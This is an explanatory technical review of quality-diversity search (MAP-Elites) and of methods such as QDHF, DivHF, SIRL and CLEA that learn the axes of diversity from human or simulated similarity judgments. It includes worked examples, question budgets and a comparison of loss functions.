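# Learning the axes of diversity from human similarity judgments in quality-diversity search

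## What quality-diversity search is and why its axes are hard to write down

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a form of optimization that returns many good, varied solutions instead of a single best one. It grew out of evolutionary computation, which improves solutions through repeated random change and selection. Many early uses were in robotics, where a walking robot with thousands of stored gaits can switch to another when it loses a leg. Researchers have since applied QD search to game levels, proteins and images. The user must first define the axes along which solutions should differ, usually by writing formulas by hand. Since 2023, two groups have worked on fitting the axes to similarity judgments instead, by showing someone a few solutions, asking which ones are alike, and deriving the axes from the answers.

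*Quality Diversity* (2016), which aimed to give the field a common framework, states the goal as a maximally diverse collection in which each member performs as well as possible. Every region of the space of possible behaviors counts equally. For example, a limping gait stays in the collection even if a trot is five times as fast, unless the search finds a faster limp.

### MAP-Elites, step by step

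*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) was the first paper to describe MAP-Elites, the standard QD algorithm, in detail. The user supplies a quality function f(x), which might return a robot's speed, and a descriptor function b(x), which returns the descriptor, a few numbers that give a solution's position on the axes of diversity. The user also cuts each axis into intervals, which divides the descriptor space (the space the axes span) into cells. The archive keeps at most one solution per cell, the best found so far, which is called the cell's elite.

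The search begins by placing a batch of random solutions in the cells that match their descriptors. The algorithm then repeats a short loop, often millions of times. It picks a filled cell at random, copies its elite, alters the copy slightly (a mutation) and measures the offspring's quality and descriptor. If the offspring's cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the algorithm puts the offspring there. Otherwise it discards the offspring. The algorithm cannot go straight to a chosen cell, because nobody can tell which control program makes a robot keep its left foot down 40% of the time without running the program and measuring the result.

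Take a two-legged robot with speed as the quality and two axes: the fraction of time that the left foot touches the ground, and the same fraction for the right foot. Cut each axis into thirds and the archive has nine cells. Four random gaits come first:

- Gait A has the descriptor (0.2, 0.3) and speed 2.
- Gait B has (0.5, 0.6) and speed 5.
- Gait C has (0.6, 0.4) and speed 3.
- Gait D has (0.9, 0.8) and speed 1.

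B and C fall into the same middle cell, so B stays and C goes. Three offspring follow. A mutation of D lands at (0.9, 0.5) with speed 1 and takes an empty cell. A mutation of B stays in the middle cell, reaches speed 6 and replaces its parent. A mutation of A lands at (0.1, 0.8) with speed 3 and takes another empty cell. The archive now holds these speeds:

| | Right foot: low | Right foot: middle | Right foot: high |
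|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot: low | 2 | empty | 3 |
| Left foot: middle | empty | 6 | empty |
| Left foot: high | empty | 1 | 1 |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 5 of 9, or 56%. The QD score is the sum of the elites' quality over all filled cells, here 2 + 3 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 13. The faster gait in the middle cell raised the QD score by 1 without changing coverage, while the slow offspring of D raised both. Quality must be zero or more, because filling an empty cell with a negative-quality solution would lower the score.

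Mouret and Clune compute coverage using only the cells that can be filled, because physical laws may rule out, say, a robot of a certain height and weight. If two of the nine cells above were impossible to fill, coverage on their definition would be 5 of 7, or 71%. An engineer who wrote the axes can often guess which cells are impossible. This is much harder when the axes are learned, so low coverage may mean either that the search was weak or that many of the cells can't be filled.

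Keeping many kinds of solutions can also help find the single best one. Mouret and Clune ran each of four algorithms 20 times on a task in which small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites found better top performers than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. When they traced the ancestry of four elites, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the archive. They presented these results as preliminary.

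### The descriptor determines what counts as different

In the example, the search dropped gait C because the robot's feet touched the ground about as often in C as in B. Perhaps C turned left while B went straight. The search would then have kept both if it had used the robot's final position as the descriptor.

The same choice arises with real robots. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave each leg of a six-legged robot its own axis, the proportion of time the leg spends on the ground. With five values per axis, the archive has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 20 million simulated trials, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 of them, or 83%, compared with 55% for random sampling. The researchers then damaged the physical robot in several ways, and it found a working gait in the archive in about a minute. Foot contact suits this job because, if a leg is missing,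 the archive has a whole region of gaits that hardly use it.

Other researchers have run MAP-Elites on the same kind of robot, using its position after three seconds of walking as the descriptor. Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* that the resulting archive is good for navigation because it holds ways of walking in many directions. However, it won't necessarily hold several ways of walking in the same direction.

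For damage recovery, a careless choice of axes does little harm. Cully and colleagues drew six axes at random from a list of 63 and tested the resulting archives in simulation. After 17 trials the damaged robot walked at a median of 0.232 meters per second, compared with 0.241 when the axes measured foot contact, and they concluded that the selection of axes is not critical. But all 63 were physical measurements that specialists had already written down, such as the energy used by each leg or the tilt of the body, so even a random draw came from a sensible list. Recovery also requires only one gait that works, whereas a person browsing an archive wants to see the alternatives.

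In the same paper, the choice of axes did cause problems for a robotic arm. Its archive used the position of the arm's end as the descriptor, and in two of 14 damage scenarios the arm reached its target in only 60% and 80% of runs. The movements that worked before and after the damage differed so much that the archive held no suitable replacement. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to a descriptor that left out important dimensions.

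With images, there is not even a sensible list of axes to choose from. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a page of interestingly different castles at dusk. Brightness and the share of red are easy to compute, but castles that differ only in how red they are would not meet that request. A viewer might care whether the castle is a ruin or a palace, whether the view is from below or from the air, or whether the image looks like a photograph or a storybook illustration. A bicycle would need a different list. Comparing raw pixels does not help, because shifting a detailed picture slightly to the left changes a large share of the pixel values, though a viewer sees the same picture. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) makes the general point that direct distance between two images is often not a relevant measure.

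We also can't derive the axes from the quality function. *Quality Diversity* observes that the diversity people find interesting usually has no intrinsic link to quality. For example, looking for creatures with different numbers of legs does not in itself lead to better walking, but people still want to see them.

### Where the axes can come from

Hand-written axes produce results that anyone can read. For example, a cell at (0.9, 0.1) holds a gait that keeps the left foot down and the right foot up nearly all the time. But Grillotti and Cully object that writing good axes takes prior knowledge of the robot, its task and its surroundings, and that the axes then limit what the search looks for. If the descriptor is the end position of an object that a robot pushes, the search looks for many destinations but ignores the variety of paths to each one.

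AURORA instead learns the axes from data. Each evaluation returns raw sensor readings or camera images, and an encoder compresses these into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. The encoder can be principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most, or an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. AURORA alternates between searching and retraining the encoder. Retraining changes every solution's descriptor, so AURORA empties the archive and adds the solutions again under their new descriptors, as *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains.

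On three simulated robot tasks, AURORA did about as well as searches with hand-written axes, and it found behaviors that were new in more ways. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise reports a very small loss of performance compared with MAP-Elites using a predefined descriptor.

An older approach starts from success. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, ran a search on practice mazes and collected the behaviors of simulated robots that reached the goal. One of their two rules gives feature k the weight

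w_k = average over successful behaviors s of |s_k − mean_k|^β,

where mean_k is the average of that feature among the successes. With β = 2 the weight is simply the feature's variance among successful behaviors. Learned weights beat hand-written axes on further mazes of the same kind. The method does need to know which runs succeeded, so it is not strictly unsupervised.

AURORA has no such guidance and covers whatever the robot can do, whether useful or not. Grillotti and Cully therefore extended it into a method called RUDA, which keeps a list of solutions that recently helped with a given task. When testing whether to add a new solution to the archive, RUDA multiplies its distances to the others by a factor that grows as the solution gets closer to those on the list. Solutions near the useful ones therefore pass the novelty test more easily, and the archive stores more of them.

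Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) proposed AutoQD, which describes a controller by how often it visits each combination of situation and action. It then applies principal component analysis, giving more weight to controllers that perform well. They tested it on six simulated control tasks with three random seeds each, and rescored every method's solutions on hand-designed axes. AutoQD had the highest QD score on all six tasks, beating even the search that had used those same axes. On Ant, a four-legged walker, AutoQD scored about 3.6 million and that search scored 1.8 million. AURORA's losses were small in the earlier tests, but on Ant it scored under 0.06 million.

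That is a strong result for axes found without human input, at least in locomotion. But Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that on a two-legged walker, AutoQD seemed to overemphasize the foot joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. On another task, it filled its archive with many controllers that slid forward through subtle joint movements, which they judged novel and diverse but slow.

A researcher can also name an axis in words, such as gloomy to cheerful, and have a language model score each solution on it, as in Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF). This works for qualities that no formula captures, but someone still has to think of the axis and name it. Similarity judgments remove that requirement, because a person who could not list what makes castles different can usually say which two of three castles look most alike. However, someone has to answer many such questions,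 and the resulting axes have no names.

### Why variance is a poor guide to what people care about

Principal component analysis first finds the unit vector w that maximizes the variance of w·x over the data x. For example, a thousand pictures of chairs might have two uncorrelated features: the brightness of the wall behind the chair, with a standard deviation of 10, and the shape of the chair's back, with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 100 and 1, so the first axis is the brightness of the wall, which accounts for 99% of the total variance. A search along that axis would return chairs in front of lighter and darker walls.

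An autoencoder trained on error summed over all pixels has a similar bias, because a large sky contributes more to the error than the expression on a small face. Rescaling the features can make the shape of the back count for more, but choosing the scale requires already knowing what people care about. Weighting by quality, as AutoQD does, helps only when the differences people want appear among the highest-scoring solutions.

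In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further object that unsupervised axes often capture the overall variance in the current solutions, which may be the wrong guide to solutions the search has yet to find. If every castle so far is shown from ground level, viewpoint doesn't vary and gets no axis. Similarity judgments partly share this problem, because people can't respond to a difference that none of the pictures show, which is a reason to keep asking for judgments as the search goes on.

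Variance and human interest may still coincide. When the raw data already consist of meaningful quantities, such as a robot's joint angles, the largest differences may well be ones an engineer would have listed, and AutoQD's scores are consistent with this. There is much less reason to expect such a match when the raw data are pixels.

### Two proposals from October 2023

Two groups had the idea of using human similarity judgments at almost the same time. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) say in a footnote to *Diversity from Human Feedback* that they posted the first version of their method, DivHF, on October 10, 2023, and that the first version of Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF) followed on October 18.

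DivHF comes from Nanjing University, with co-authors at the Southern University of Science and Technology and Tencent AI Lab. Wang and colleagues wanted to formulate the general problem of learning a descriptor from human feedback and solve it in a way that works with any algorithm for producing diverse solutions. They tried it with MAP-Elites. Part of their motivation came from games such as StarCraft and Dota, where even experts struggle to define a suitable measure of behavior, but a human player can tell when two AI teammates play alike and gets bored with them.

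Ding and colleagues started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread technique that fits a reward to people's preferences and then trains a model to maximize it. They argued that RLHF commonly aims at the average preference, which suits creative work badly because people want a range of results. They proposed learning diversity from human feedback, as RLHF learns quality, and continuing to refine the axes as the search finds new solutions. Text-to-image generation was a central application. The group included Jeff Clune, co-author of the MAP-Elites paper, and Joel Lehman, who had worked on learned axes for mazes in 2016.

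Both methods use a fitted descriptor in a search that tries an enormous number of mutations and keeps every one that lands in an empty cell. If the descriptor responds to something people do not notice, such as a faint texture in the background, a mutation that changes only the texture will fill a new cell. Such a solution is called an exploit because it scores as different on the learned axes, though people would not count it as a real alternative. Exploits raise coverage and QD score just as real alternatives do, because both metrics are calculated from the descriptor. Evidence for learned axes therefore has to show whether people find the resulting alternatives different and worth having, and whether the search can satisfy the learned axes without supplying such alternatives.

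## Asking people which solutions are alike

Both methods start by collecting judgments of similarity. Ratings of how alike two castles are on a scale from 1 to 10 can be inconsistent, because one person's 6 may be another's 8, and the same person's 6 may drift after fifty castles. Yes-or-no answers don't solve this, because each judge still has to decide how much resemblance is enough. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) makes this point about robot movements and cites research finding that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones. It shows people three movements and asks which two are most alike.

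People also don't have to name the axes when they make comparisons. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm carries a mug over a table with a laptop on it. A person may pick two movements as most alike even though the paths look different, because both stay close to the table and far from the laptop.

Comparisons don't determine the scale or direction of the axes, because doubling every distance in descriptor space, or rotating the whole space by 30 degrees, leaves every comparison unchanged. The direction matters because MAP-Elites cuts each axis into intervals, so two castles that shared a cell may land in different ones after a rotation. The judge also has to pick the closest two every time, even when all three castles are nearly identical, and that answer looks the same as one about three very different castles. Comparisons therefore don't show how far apart two solutions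 must be before people count them as real alternatives.

### Two question formats

Ding and colleagues show people a reference solution and two others, and ask which of the two is more similar to the reference. Each answer gives at most 1 bit of information because there are only two options.

Wang and colleagues also show three solutions, but ask which two are the most similar and which two are the most different. Three solutions form only three pairs, so these two choices rank all three pairs by similarity. With six possible rankings, each response gives at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information.

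Take a photograph of a ruin (R), a photograph of a palace (P) and a drawing of a ruin (D). Suppose a judge finds R and D the most similar and P and D the most different. Writing d for distance, the DivHF answer is

d(R, D) < d(R, P) < d(P, D).

The QDHF question with R as the reference yields only d(R, D) < d(R, P). Recovering the full order would take two or three such questions, each with a different picture as the reference. Bobu and colleagues ask a question that gives more information than one QDHF question but less than the full order. The answer identifies the closest of the three pairs, which provides at most 1.6 bits.

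These are upper limits, which apply only when every answer is equally likely. If earlier answers already make it nearly certain that the judge will choose R and D, asking again adds almost nothing. The longer question also requires two decisions. The DivHF experiments don't show how long a person would take to answer it, because a program answered instead. Wang and colleagues chose three solutions because with two, the judge would have to give an exact similarity value, and with many, each question would take too long. They also consider the most similar and most different pairs the easiest to identify, and their fitting step uses only those two pairs.

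A question could also compare two pairs, such as whether A and B are more alike than C and D. *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) avoids this format because people find it hard to compare the sizes of two unrelated differences. Comparisons among three items are easier, but the paper cites research in which people found them extremely tedious, which could lead to mistakes in long sessions.

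### How many answers it takes to place solutions

Suppose we want to arrange 100 castles in a low-dimensional space so that their distances agree with every possible comparison. There are 485,100 questions of the form "Is A closer to B or to C?", but many are redundant because positions in a low-dimensional space constrain one another.

Jamieson and Nowak find the minimum number of answers needed by considering one new item at a time. Suppose ten castles already have positions on a plane and we want to place an eleventh. The points equally far from any two of the ten form a line, and the eleventh castle is closer to whichever of the two is on its side of that line. These lines cut the plane into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking of the ten castles by their closeness to the new one. By their formula, there are at most 916 regions, although ten items can be ranked in about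 3.6 million ways. A yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit of information, so identifying one of 916 regions can take 10 answers even with the best choice of questions.

With k castles in place, the number of regions grows roughly as k^(2d), so its logarithm grows in proportion to d log k. Summing this over all n castles gives a minimum on the order of d n log n answers. For 100 castles on a plane (d = 2), 2 × 100 × log₂ 100 is about 1,300, though this leaves out a constant factor.

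Jamieson and Nowak proved that fewer answers are not enough, but they only conjectured that this many are. They support the conjecture with simulations of up to 30 items in one to three dimensions. It assumes that each question is chosen based on the earlier answers, and that any question whose answer already follows from them is skipped. They also proved that if questions are picked at random, the number needed for an exact arrangement grows as n³, so nearly all of the 485,100 would be necessary.

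Random questions work much better if we accept some mistakes. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, assume that some answers are wrong and try to predict new answers well. This takes only on the order of d n log n random answers, because predictions can be accurate overall even if they get a few of the closest comparisons wrong, while an exact arrangement must get them all right. The gap between the fitted arrangement's error and the lowest achievable error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers halves the upper bound on the gap.

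### Why fitting a projection can take fewer

A quality-diversity search produces far too many solutions to place each one by asking people about it. In the robotic arm experiment, QDHF generated 100 solutions in each of 1,000 rounds. For 100,000 solutions in two dimensions, d n log₂ n is over 3 million questions. The search also couldn't assign an offspring to a cell until people had answered questions about it.

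QDHF avoids this by describing each solution with a list of measured features and learning a projection, a fixed formula that turns the features into a descriptor. The answers only have to determine the formula, which then applies to any number of offspring. With p features and d axes, a linear projection has d × p weights. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) showed that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as d × p when the features vary equally in all directions. It grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

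In the arm experiment, QDHF reduced 20 features to two axes, so it had 40 weights to learn from 1,000 answers, or 25 answers per weight. For images, the features were 512 numbers from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and QDHF learned 1,024 weights from 10,000 answers, about 10 per weight. The maze experiment used only 200 answers. Its features were the robot's two coordinates at each step of a 250-step run, which implies around 1,000 weights, or about one answer for every five weights. But the robot's position changes little from one step to the next, so the 500 coordinates amounted to far fewer independent features. We shouldn't expect so few answers to be enough when features vary independently.

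The saving also depends on having the right features. If CLIP assigns nearly the same numbers to two castles that people find very different, no projection can separate them without stretching everything else, and more answers won't help. Placing castles directly from the answers avoids this limitation because it uses no features.

### The budgets in practice

| Task | Method | Answers | What supplied them |
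|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | QDHF | 200 | A program comparing the robots' final positions |
| Robotic arm | QDHF | 1,000 | A program comparing the positions of the arm's end |
| Images | QDHF | 10,000 | DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments |
| Simulated walking and running | DivHF | 25,000 | A program comparing how long each foot touched the ground |

Programs, not people, answered all of these questions during the search. In the maze, arm and locomotion tasks, an oracle looked up the true descriptor and answered accordingly. For images, the stand-in judge was DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of other images (the NIGHTS dataset).

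*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), a study of robot customization, gives a rough idea of how long these budgets would take people to answer. Its participants took 27 seconds on average to choose a favorite from three robot signals. At that pace, 200 answers would take an hour and a half, 1,000 would take seven and a half hours, 10,000 would take 75 hours and 25,000 would take nearly 190 hours. Comparing three still images is probably much faster, but comparing three clips of a running robot may not be, and locomotion had the largest budget. Wang and colleagues also tried 10,000 and 50,000 answers and found that too few could hurt accuracy. They list the number of questions as a limitation of DivHF.

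### Similarity questions put to people

Bobu and colleagues ran the closest available test of such questions with real users. Their method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), trains a network to give similar movements similar outputs. They wanted features that would help a robot learn many users' preferences, and did not use these features as axes for a search.

The first experiments used simulated judges. In the harder of two tasks, the network received 2,037 numbers describing a movement of a seven-jointed arm, but the judge's answers depended on only four features, such as the distance to a laptop. After 100 answers, SIRL without any pretraining predicted preferences no better than chance. With more answers, up to 1,000, it did better than networks trained without human input or on preferences alone.

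Ten people then took part in a study with the same arm. The researchers first explained two features, the distances to the table and to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, and SIRL learned from all 1,000 answers together. The researchers then assigned each participant a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that requires the arm to stay high above the table. With that scenario in mind, each participant made 100 choices between movements.

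The learned features were twice as predictive of the two true distances as the output of a random, untrained network, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). They also predicted participants' choices better. To test the features on someone new, the researchers trained on nine people's answers and predicted the tenth person's choices, repeating this for each participant. Their advantage over the untrained network was almost the same size.

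A random network was a reasonable baseline, since in the simulations it often did better than networks trained on preferences, and Bobu and colleagues chose it as the best realistic alternative. It is more concerning that the gain in predicting choices was much smaller than in simulation. There were also few participants, all aged 20 to 28 and most with technical backgrounds. They were told in advance which two distances mattered, so the study shows that similarity answers can convey features people already have in mind. It does not show that the answers can uncover features nobody has named, which is the main reason for using them in quality-diversity search. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' view of the task.

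### What an answer depends on

People judging similarity can only respond to what is on the screen. Participants in the SIRL study could rotate the view, replay each movement and see its path as a line, yet some found the flat display deceptive and judged similarity differently from different viewpoints. A single frame would hide even more, because two gaits with different rhythms can pass through the same pose. Plots can also mislead. Dennler and colleagues note that a robot's gestures of fear and excitement have very similar joint angles but very different social meanings, so someone comparing graphs of the angles would probably judge the gestures more alike than someone watching the robot would.

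This difficulty does not arise with the oracles. A robot's final position in a maze is visible in one picture, so a person could plausibly give the same answers as the oracle. The DivHF oracle compares the exact fraction of time that each foot spends on the ground. Most people could not do that from three clips of a running robot, and might notice its posture or speed instead. Accuracy with 25,000 oracle answers is therefore weak evidence of what 25,000 human answers would yield.

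Even with a clear view, the judge has to decide which differences matter. R and D show the same kind of building, while R and P are both photographs. Someone choosing a location for a film would probably pair the ruins, but someone choosing a style for a book cover might pair the photographs. The question "Which two are most alike?" leaves that choice to the judge. A narrower instruction would make the answers more consistent, but it would bring back some of the work of naming axes. Some SIRL participants struggled to trade off even two distances when both changed at once. Bobu and colleagues suggest building up the features in stages and using the current estimate of what matters to choose clearer questions.

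The other items in a question can also influence the answer. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity does not behave like distance. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. When people were asked which of three countries was most like Austria, more chose Hungary and fewer chose Sweden if the third option was Norway instead of Poland. But the distance between two descriptors is the same in both directions and does not depend on the other items shown.

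The first effect matters most for QDHF, which uses one solution as the reference. The second could affect either format, because a pair can appear with different solutions in different questions. A judge might say that B is closer to A than C is, that C is closer to A than D is, and that D is closer to A than B is. No arrangement of the four solutions can satisfy all three answers, however many axes it has. An oracle's answers never conflict in this way, because they are all computed from fixed positions.

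Judges also differ. Suppose six out of ten people judge by the type of building and four by whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing. Each person is consistent, but when the two criteria conflict, the pooled answers split 60 to 40. A single distance can match only one group's answer to each such question, so the fit treats the other group's answers as errors. If the fitted axes mostly follow the majority, R and D may share a cell, and the search will discard one of them even though the four people who judge by medium would all see them as different.

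Ding and colleagues tested QDHF with randomly flipped answers, which lack the consistent pattern of a minority's answers. The SIRL result for newcomers is more encouraging, though all ten participants had heard about the same two distances, which made them less likely to disagree. Wang and colleagues leave differences between people to future work. Learning separate axes for each person would avoid averaging across people, but each person would have to answer enough questions to fit their own axes.

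### Inferring similarity from what people explore

Dennler and colleagues object that answering similarity questions is a chore people must finish before they can do what they came to do. Their method, contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA), instead infers the answers from what people choose to look at while customizing a robot.

Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small household robot that helps find lost items. For example, one signal had to show that the robot was searching. Participants could choose from 5,192 videos for its screen, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. The interface displayed up to 100 options at a time, representing each with a video frame, a picture of the sound's frequencies or a graph of joint angles. CLEA counted the options a person tried on the robot as explored and the rest as ignored. It then formed triplets from two explored options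 and one ignored option, or from one explored and two ignored, and treated the two from the same group as alike.

Participants made an average of 72.72 such explorations, at about 9 seconds each. They could also choose a favorite from three options, which they did 15.32 times on average, at 27 seconds each. If someone tries five of the 100 options on a screen, that choice yields 23,275 triplets, but they mostly repeat the same information. There are about 75 million ways to choose five options from 100, so the choice carries at most 26 bits, about as much as ten DivHF answers.

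To test the features, the researchers asked 42 new people to rank robot behaviors and measured how well a simple model could learn their preferences. Across three types of signal and five feature sizes, CLEA combined with an autoencoder did best in 12 of 15 comparisons, and CLEA alone did best in one. The researchers compared CLEA only with autoencoders, large pretrained networks and a random network, so the study does not show whether exploration works better or worse than asking about similarity.

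When the aim is to learn axes of diversity, people's choices of what to explore are also doubtful evidence of which solutions are alike. Someone might try a dog's bark and an electronic chime because they are so different, but CLEA would treat the two sounds as alike. It would also treat two ignored sounds as alike, even if they had nothing in common except that nobody tried them. This may do no harm when predicting what people like, but axes fitted this way could reflect how interesting a solution looks more than how it differs from the others. A search that spreads its solutions along those axes would then keep dull solutions by design.

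## Fitting axes to the answers

After collecting the judge's answers, QDHF and DivHF train a model to compute the descriptor. They start with arbitrary weights (the model's adjustable numbers), compare the resulting distances with the answers, and gradually change the weights to reduce the disagreement.

### From a solution to a descriptor

Ding and colleagues compute the descriptor as z = g(f(x), θ), where f extracts the p features of a solution x and g is the projection, with weights θ. Because the projection is linear, each axis is a weighted sum of the features:

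axis value = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_p f_p(x).

Training changes the weights and leaves f alone.

In the robotic arm experiment, a solution is a list of ten joint angles. The extractor adds up the angles along the arm to get the direction of each segment, then takes the cosine and sine of each direction to make 20 features. The horizontal position of the arm's end is a weighted sum of the ten cosines, with the segment lengths as weights, and the vertical position is the same sum of the ten sines. The oracle compared solutions using exactly these two positions, so a perfect set of weights existed. One also existed for the maze, where the oracle compared final positions and the features included them. Success on these tasks shows that training can find the right weights when they exist, but nobody knows whether any weighted sum of CLIP's 512 numbers matches the way people compare castles.

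Features can also contain the necessary information in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Suppose the maze judge cared about how far each robot had traveled rather than where it stopped. The coordinates at every step determine the length of the path, but computing it requires squares and square roots, so no linear projection could produce that axis. Ding and colleagues point out that their framework also accepts nonlinear projections with several layers. With a linear projection, the user would have to think of path length in advance and add it to the features.

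Wang and colleagues train the features and the axes together. Their network processes the record of a robot's movement step by step, forward and backward, and outputs the descriptor. At the layer sizes they give, it has more than two million weights, compared with 40 for the arm. Such a network can learn nonlinear quantities that nobody listed, but it can't learn differences that the record doesn't contain.

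### Two ways to score an answer

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the descriptors disagree with an answer. Suppose the judge finds x1 more similar to x2 than to x3, and let z1, z2 and z3 be their descriptors. QDHF uses a hinge loss,

max(0, m + D(z1, z2) − D(z1, z3)),

where D is distance and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once x3 is farther from x1 than x2 is, by at least m.

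DivHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that one option beats another in a comparison. Here the options are pairs of solutions. The judge has picked x1 and x2 as the most similar pair, and x1 and x3 as the most different. (Any two of the three pairs share a solution, here x1.) The model gives this answer the probability

P = exp(λ·sim(z1, z2)) / [exp(λ·sim(z1, z2)) + exp(λ·sim(z1, z3))],

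where sim measures similarity and λ, the temperature, sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log P, which falls toward zero as P approaches 1.

For example, three castles have two features each, sky brightness and degree of ruin, with values x1 = (0.2, 0.9), x2 = (0.8, 0.8) and x3 = (0.3, 0.1). The judge says that x2 is closer to x1, since both are ruins. We can compare an axis based only on sky brightness with one based only on degree of ruin, using m = 0.1, λ = 1 and negative distance as the similarity.

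| | Distance x1 to x2 | Distance x1 to x3 | Hinge loss | Probability P | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky axis | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Ruin axis | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Both losses favor the ruin axis, but many other axes also agree with the judge's answer. An axis with weight a on the sky and b on the ruin agrees whenever |0.6a − 0.1b| < |0.1a − 0.8b|. If we draw the two features as perpendicular directions on a page, this one answer rules out about 41% of the directions an axis could take, and further answers narrow the choice.

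The hinge loss and the cross-entropy differ in how they treat an answer that the axes already satisfy. In this example, both depend only on the gap D(z1, z3) − D(z1, z2), which is −0.5 on the sky axis and 0.7 on the ruin axis. Widening the gap on the sky axis lowers the hinge loss by the same amount. Widening it on the ruin axis leaves the hinge loss unchanged, so the answer no longer affects training. The cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap widens, at a rate of λ(1 − P) per unit, which is 0.62 on the sky axis and still 0.33 on the ruin axis. Under the cross-entropy, two such satisfied answers can therefore outweigh one violated answer if they pull the weights in the opposite direction.

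Wang and colleagues prefer the cross-entropy to the hinge loss because it optimizes a proportion rather than a difference, which they say eliminates the effects of scaling. But dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the numerator gives P = 1/(1 + exp(−λ·gap)), which also depends only on a difference. Scale still matters as well, since doubling every distance in the example raises P on the ruin axis from 0.67 to 0.80. The cross-entropy did predict the oracle's answers better in their tests, possibly because answers that the axes already satisfy still contribute to the loss.

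The Bradley-Terry model is better justified as a description of judges who make mistakes. In *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019), the chance of each answer depends on the difference between two squared distances, so a judge often errs on close calls and rarely on obvious ones. P behaves the same way. Neither loss handles a misclick on an obvious comparison well, because both penalties grow in proportion to the size of the violation, and so the misclick affects the weights about as strongly as any answer can.

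### What comparisons leave undetermined

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or rescaling the descriptor space leaves every comparison unchanged. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proved that under ideal conditions any arrangement that fits the answers approaches the true one, apart from those four changes. The conditions are that a judge answers every possible question about more and more points, and that the points fill a connected region.

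Real judgments fall short of these conditions. With too few answers, the arrangement isn't determined even up to those changes, according to *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019). The solutions also may not fill a connected region. Suppose castles differ along one axis and form two distant groups, day scenes and night scenes, with nothing in between. Moving the night scenes even farther away would change no answer, so we can't work out from the comparisons how many cells should separate the groups. The hinge loss sets only a minimum scale through m. If every gap is already wider than m, doubling all the weights leaves the loss at zero.

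Rotating the space doesn't change how well it fits the answers, so a learned axis need not match a property that people would name. Suppose people compare castles by how ruined they are and how high the viewpoint is. Axes for ruin and viewpoint height fit the answers exactly as well as axes turned by 45 degrees, which measure ruin plus height and ruin minus height, combinations that few people would list as properties of castles.

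Both groups of researchers observed such rotations. In the maze, Ding and colleagues found that QDHF had learned a rotated version of the map, and Wang and colleagues could roughly recover the foot-contact axes by turning their learned space counterclockwise. Both groups could recognize the rotations because they had the true axes for comparison. Ding and colleagues had no true axes for images of a bear in a national park, so they interpreted the learned axes by looking at the pictures. Along the horizontal axis, the bear became smaller and land gave way to water, so one axis combined two properties that a person would probably list separately.

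Rotation can also change coverage. Suppose the possible solutions fill a square in the true descriptor space, so a grid drawn around the square has no empty cells. If the learned space turns the square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright grid that contains it has twice the area, so the same solutions fill only about half the cells. After fitting, a researcher could rotate the space to line up the axes with recognizable properties without worsening the fit to the answers.

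### Cosine similarity leaves more open

The DivHF experiments treat descriptors as arrows from the origin and measure the similarity of two descriptors by the cosine of the angle between them. The descriptors (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) point the same way, so their similarity is 1, the highest possible value, although they lie near opposite corners of a unit square. When a method compares cosines, the answers therefore leave the length of each solution's descriptor undetermined, whereas comparing distances leaves one overall scale undetermined.

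Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved that enough cosine comparisons determine a set of points up to rotation and reflection. They assume that the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so only their directions need to be recovered, but DivHF's network does not restrict its descriptors to a sphere.

Unlike the angle-based loss, the archive depends on a descriptor's length. A grid assigns cells by coordinates, so (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) land far apart even though they lie in the same direction. Wang and colleagues score their results in a CVT archive, which places each solution with the nearest of many center points, normally by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Under either rule, two descriptors that training treated as identical can fill different cells. A loss based on angles gives no reason to expect Euclidean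 distances to match people's judgments, although Wang and colleagues say that users can combine a learned descriptor with any distance measure. Training on the distance that the archive uses would remove the mismatch.

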